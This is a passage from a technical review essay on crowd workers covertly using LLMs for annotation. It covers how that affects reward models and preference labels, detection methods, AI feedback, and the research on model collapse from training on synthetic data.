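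They then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. When the cheaters used GPT-4, the method's average AUC on the preference data was 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the four alternatives. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so random guessing would give 0.5.

The method is useful for screening but gives weak grounds for dismissing anyone. In their simulation, the researchers treated every original worker as honest, although they acknowledge that some may have cheated. An honest worker who shares the LLM's preferences would also score close to zero. The method needs several people to label the same question, which raises the cost, and the buyer has to guess which LLM the cheaters use. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest trying each likely model and keeping a worker's lowest score. The models they tested are now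 old, and the strongest was GPT-4. If newer models match human preferences more closely, the method will have less distinctively human agreement to reward.

### How many bad labels a reward model tolerates

If some copied labels get through, the damage depends on how they differ from the labels people would have given. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. The reward signal (the average gap in score between the better and the worse answer) halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for a small model and when 32.6% were swapped for a larger one.

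Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2 between their scores. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, but with less confidence. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would leave the ranking of answers unchanged, so halving the signal is less alarming than it sounds.

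Accuracy is also somewhat more informative than Wu suggests. Swapping half the labels reduced the model to chance and lowered its accuracy by 17.4 points, so the clean model had an advantage of only about 17 points over chance. A 4.5-point drop removes about a quarter of that advantage. But a developer with no clean model for comparison would not know that accuracy had fallen. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The real improvement shrank as corruption increased, while the corrupted models' own scores kept rising.

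Wu did not test labels from an LLM, and random swaps are a poor substitute for them. Swaps exaggerate the harm in one respect, because a swapped label is always the opposite of the original, while an LLM often agrees with people. If an LLM agrees with people on 70% of comparisons and workers copy 30% of their labels from it, only 9% of all labels change.

In another respect, random swaps understate the harm. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, while the LLM always prefers the longer one. Swapping 30% of labels at random still leaves the shorter answer ahead, with 54% of the labels. If 30% of workers copy the LLM instead, the shorter answer gets only 0.7 × 60% = 42%, and the reward model learns the opposite of what most people want. More labels from the same crowd would reinforce the mistake. Accuracy on held-out labels would not reveal the problem if those labels came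 from that crowd too.

Wu's own results support the view that the pattern of errors matters. Swapping the 30% of labels where the reward model scored the two answers closest together nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% where it scored them furthest apart left the signal largely intact. The experiment still needs repeating with labels that workers, or simulated workers, actually copied from an LLM.

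### Replacing most human labels openly

Hidden LLM labels would matter less if developers could safely use LLM labels on purpose, a practice called AI feedback. Developers then know which model gave each label and what instructions it had, and they can check its errors.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) propose using AI feedback for most labels and people for the difficult ones. An LLM labels every comparison, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. When the reward model scores the LLM's preferred response much higher than the other, the label is probably right. When the scores are close or favor the other response, people check many of the labels. The developer then retrains the reward model on the corrected data and repeats the process.

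This method matched the quality of full human labelling on HH-RLHF and TL;DR (a dataset of summaries) with 6 to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the fully human labels. These results are strong evidence that developers do not need a person for every label.

Human labels are still needed, however. Xu and colleagues found that AI feedback alone fell short, and they judged their method by how well it recovered labels people had already given. The few remaining human labels also matter more, because they correct the LLM where it is most likely to be wrong. A worker who secretly asks an LLM about those cases could put back the errors the buyer is paying to remove.

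How much a developer loses by using AI feedback also depends on what the human labels were for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. Annotators may apply the developer's judgment to new cases, supply independent evidence, or have a say in how the system behaves because they represent the public. An LLM that follows instructions well could serve the first purpose. A label copied from an LLM is poor independent evidence, since many workers may have copied from the same model. It also gives the public no say, even if the worker would have chosen the same answer. Casper and colleagues' claim that outsourcing defeats the purpose of oversight is therefore strongest where developers say they are consulting people.

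### Whether people's own labels express preferences

Excluding LLMs from labeling would not guarantee good labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or make one up from whatever the question brings to mind. They examined two datasets in which people scored AI answers or prompts on a 100-point scale. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

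These inconsistencies did not cancel out. In the dataset on harmful prompts, less consistent people gave lower harm ratings, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether removing their labels would produce a better model. They accept that many labels reflect real preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

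Wu found that direct choices were also unstable. Fifty people on Prolific chose between AI answers and then had to justify some of their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the swap only 18 times. About a third of the justifications still described the answer the person had really chosen, so the result does not show that the original choices were meaningless.

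Unstable human labels weaken the case for treating every human answer as a gold standard, but hidden LLM use can still do harm. When people have no real preference, their answers may be partly noise, whereas an LLM may add the same bias every time. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people answer consistently, but this could even favour workers who copy an LLM, because a model may well be more consistent than a person. Buyers would need to combine this check with a test for copying, such as peer prediction.

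### Crowd workers as a filter

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues predicted that crowd workers would serve as an "important human filter" for model output. People play much the same role in Xu and colleagues' method, and OpenAI's contractors now do similar work at scale. The prediction was not entirely new, since people were already rating model outputs for RLHF before ChatGPT.

The filter works only if the people in it use their own judgment. OpenAI's projects have a second layer of contractors who review the first layer's work, and the rules forbid these reviewers, too, from using AI, including Grammarly and translation tools.

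*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents should handle private information, gives annotators AI help only after they have chosen between two answers and explained why. They then see an AI-written comparison of the information in each answer, which doesn't recommend either one, and may revise their choice. This keeps the project's own AI from influencing the first choice, although annotators could still consult another chatbot. Comparing the first and revised choices would also show how much the AI's help changes the preferences people report.

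## Whether contaminated human data contributes to model collapse

Veselovsky and colleagues also raised a longer-term concern about models trained on other models' output. Over successive generations, such models can lose rare cases and later decline in quality, a process researchers call model collapse.

Veselovsky and his coauthors made cautious claims about whether contaminated human data contributes to model collapse. The Mechanical Turk paper mentions a widespread fear that LLMs will write much of what people find online, and says this "may degrade the performance" of LLMs trained on synthetic text. That phrase refers to text on the web, not to the 46 summaries. The paper also raises its own concern that the popularity of LLMs will make human data harder to acquire. The 2025 article relates the problem more closely to crowd work, warning that LLM-generated data may degrade later models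 trained on it and that the long tail of human behaviour matters for training capable models. Neither study trained a model on the workers' summaries, so neither tested the idea.

MIT Technology Review made the connection more directly in a June 2023 article, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI*. The article explained that companies feed gig workers' data into AI models. Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist then at Oxford who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that models can absorb errors from other models' output and amplify them over time, and that there was no simple fix. He described a mechanism and did not claim that anyone had traced harm to crowd work.

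### How rare cases disappear

Both crowd-work papers cite Shumailov's research. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a *Nature* article that began as a 2023 preprint. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the data, its rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

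They identify three sources of error: finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. The first is enough to cause collapse. A small example with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how:

1. Draw M samples from the distribution.
2. Fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable.
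3. Discard the samples, draw M new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the distances come out slightly too small. On average, each round multiplies the variance by (1 − 1/M), and after *n* rounds:

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^*n*

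With M = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With M = 10,000, about 99% remains.

The 37% is an average over many possible runs, and a few unusually high runs pull it up. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The *Nature* theorem uses a slightly different estimate that corrects the average shrinkage, but the variance still eventually falls to zero because the random changes multiply. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

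Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast collapse happens. For a normal distribution, the number of training rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. For text, how long a word lasts depends on how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, while a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive, so common material can look intact long after much of the rare material has gone.

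### What happened to a language model

Shumailov and colleagues then tried the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and had it write the next 64. They then trained the next generation on this synthetic text, which was as large as the original dataset.

They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds real text harder to predict. Further training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. In later generations, which trained only on synthetic text, perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance worsened only slightly.

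Some of the output was much worse than one would expect from the averages. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that repetitive text might be the cause, but penalising repetition made perplexity worse. Their use of beam search may have contributed, because it looks for highly probable continuations and so passes over unusual ones from the start.

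### The case for keeping old data

The main objection to these experiments is that developers rarely throw away all their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, they either replaced the existing data with new synthetic data or added the synthetic data to everything collected before. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse, while adding to it kept test error level or reduced it.

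Their analysis of a simpler, linear model explains why. Suppose that learning from one batch of noisy data adds an error of *e*. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another *e*, and ten rounds give 10*e*. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/*i* of the data in round *i*, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*²:

total error = *e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

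After ten rounds that is about 1.55*e*, and it never exceeds 1.65*e*, however many rounds follow. Dataset size alone does not explain this, because the language models still got worse when the researchers used equally large datasets made up entirely of new synthetic text.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI-written text on the web must ruin future models, but it doesn't show that rare cases are safe. In a test on images of faces, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the original data, whether people or models wrote it, but provides little evidence about the variety of human writing.

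Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that much of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. They found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error, some require error to grow without limit, and others concern the loss of variety or rare cases, or the appearance of invented cases. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

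The *Nature* theorem also mixes two effects, the drift of the fitted distribution's mean and the shrinking of its variance. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distribution moves ever further from the original because of the drift, not the shrinking variance.

They conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely while developers keep adding data and improving its quality, but they expect models to lose some rare cases and do not know how many. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent assessment of the first. The distinction between catastrophic failure and the loss of rare cases is still useful here, because Veselovsky and his coauthors were worried about losing rare cases.

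Their forecast concerns pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, where crowd work makes up too little of the data to matter much. They report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. A million summaries from crowd workers, at 150 tokens each, would make up 0.001% of that. The risk is more serious for smaller datasets that developers buy for a particular purpose, where a third of the answers might come from an LLM.

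### When a small share matters

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied mixtures of real and synthetic data, and their result needs no long chain of generations. In their basic model, the synthetic examples have realistic inputs, but their labels follow a somewhat wrong rule. This resembles a worker who uses ChatGPT to label genuine texts. When the number of examples *n* is large compared with the number of input variables *d*, the test error is roughly:

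error = σ² × *d*/*n* + *p*² × *c*²

Here σ² is the random noise in the labels, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so adding data eventually stops helping. The researchers call this plateau strong model collapse, and say that a synthetic share of 1% can cause it.

That is true, but the effect is noticeable only if the dataset is large enough. If σ² and *c*² both equal 1, a 1% share of LLM answers creates an error floor of 0.0001, which equals the ordinary error only at about 10,000 examples per input variable. With a 30% share, the floor is 0.09 and equals the ordinary error at about 11 examples per variable. Prevention is also worthwhile because the floor depends on the square of the share. Cutting the share from 27.6% to 15.9%, as the strictest measures did on Prolific, would lower the floor by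 two thirds if the remaining LLM answers were no worse.

Dohmatob and colleagues found plateaus in experiments with images of handwritten digits. Their evidence from language models is weaker. With GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed improvement, but the researchers only expected a plateau to follow. The stories they used as real data also came from an LLM.

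*The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a retraining loop on C4, a large collection of web text, with synthetic shares from 10% to 90% over ten generations. Its fitted equation implies that perplexity rises by about 2% after ten generations with a 10% share, by 18% with a 30% share, and more than fourfold with a 90% share. The equation has a squared term, as does Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, but this match is limited evidence because the square was assumed before the equation was fitted.

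*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replace real data, but adds that the outcome changes if even 1% of the data is real. This does not contradict the warning about 1% synthetic data, because a little real data can stop errors from growing with each generation without eliminating the permanent error that a small share of synthetic data can cause. More data of the same mixture will not remove that error.

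### How crowd work differs from the experiments

Contaminated crowd data differ somewhat from each of these set-ups. Workers add model-written text to part of a dataset, the buyer does not know which part, and the buyer usually trains a different model from the one that wrote the text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models learning from one another.

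For a loop to form, workers would also have to use the buyer's new model, or a later one trained on its output, to produce the next dataset. This could happen if a major AI company bought contaminated data to train its own chatbot. A university team that trains a small classifier on crowd answers may get a biased classifier, but workers will not use it to write the next batch of answers.

No model had been trained on the LLM-written summaries from Prolific, so their greater similarity is not itself model collapse, but it is a reason to expect that a model trained on them would be narrower. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between training on model output and having an unchanged model rewrite text repeatedly. Such rewriting can even make sentences more diverse.

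Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that some workers lightly edited ChatGPT's text and were then less likely to admit using it. Correcting a mistake in a summary adds human knowledge, but swapping a few words to evade a detector adds almost none. The experiments on collapse do not separate these two kinds of editing. Velutharambath and colleagues report that detectors have particular trouble with text that a person and an AI wrote together.

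### Why missing labels matter

Accumulation does not require anyone to label each text as human or synthetic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on all the accumulated data and avoided collapse because the original data were still included. Developers can do something similar with data that predate ChatGPT, but those data don't cover new questions, such as which of two answers from a 2026 chatbot is better.

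Hidden LLM use by crowd workers leaves developers with less fresh human data than they think they have. If a developer buys text from a crowd to make up 10% of each training set, but 30% of the crowd's answers come from an LLM, only 7% of the training set is new human text. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews theoretical results that guarantee stability only if a substantial share of real data remains. Developers cannot check whether they meet that condition when LLM text is labelled as human.

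Other remedies depend more directly on labels that distinguish real from synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues studied weighting the two differently and found that, with plenty of real data, the best weight for poor synthetic examples approaches zero. A developer who believes that every crowd answer is human will give LLM-written answers full weight. A second remedy, mixing real data with improved synthetic data over several rounds, also requires developers to tell the two apart. The researchers end by stressing the need to preserve and label real data.

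A detector can supply some of the missing labels. If an LLM wrote 300 of 1,000 summaries, and a detector catches 97% of LLM text and wrongly flags 9% of human text, deleting everything it flags leaves 637 human summaries and nine synthetic ones. If editing the LLM text lowers the catch rate to 60%, 120 synthetic summaries remain and make up 16% of the dataset. The 63 deleted human summaries may not be a random sample either, since they are the ones that most resemble ChatGPT's style.

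Buyers can also keep text they suspect an LLM wrote and label it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 12 of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM text in their data did this. Labeling takes little effort and lets anyone who later trains on the data decide what to do with the text.

### Veselovsky's work on better synthetic data

Veselovsky was not opposed to synthetic data. In May 2023, shortly before the Mechanical Turk study, he, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, a paper on how to improve it. They call synthetic data "unfaithful" when its distribution differs from that of the real data a researcher cares about. Their test case was sarcasm on Twitter, which is rare and hard to label.

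A simple request to ChatGPT produced tweets on a narrow range of topics, with obvious signs of sarcasm such as starting with "Oh" or "Wow". The researchers tried three remedies. *Grounding* put a real tweet in the prompt and asked the model for similar tweets or a rewrite. *Taxonomy-based generation* had the model list kinds of sarcasm, then write examples of each. *Filtering* used a detector to remove tweets that looked synthetic.

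They trained a small classifier on each synthetic dataset and tested it on real tweets that people had labelled. They scored it by macro-F1, which gives the sarcastic and non-sarcastic classes equal weight, so that a classifier cannot score well by ignoring the rarer one:

| Training data or method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Real tweets with human labels | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT labelling the test tweets directly | 0.59 |
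| Synthetic, grounded in real tweets | 0.55 |
| Synthetic, grounding plus taxonomy | 0.51 |
| Synthetic, simple prompt | 0.48 |
| Calling every tweet non-sarcastic | 0.43 |
| Synthetic, grounding plus filtering | 0.26 |

Grounding closed more than half of the gap between the simple prompt and real data. The authors concluded that synthetic data could be a cheap alternative to human annotation and might help to train future language models. The study tested one difficult task with one small classifier, so the exact scores may not carry over to others. But the result fits the later research on collapse, in that synthetic data worked better when real examples guided its generation.

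Filtering did worst, even though the filtered tweets scored as the most real on the detector. The researchers suggest that a better detector might help. Their data were entirely synthetic, so the result does not prove that filtering would damage a mostly human dataset. But it shows that text can pass a detector and still be poor training data. A buyer who filters crowd answers with a detector should therefore also test a model trained on those answers, using data known to come from humans.

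They also found that when ChatGPT wrote several tweets from one real example, the later ones covered more topics and used more interesting forms of sarcasm than the first. A researcher who deliberately makes synthetic data can ask for ten versions and keep them all. Crowd workers who each paste in the first answer they get would give the buyer the model's least varied output.
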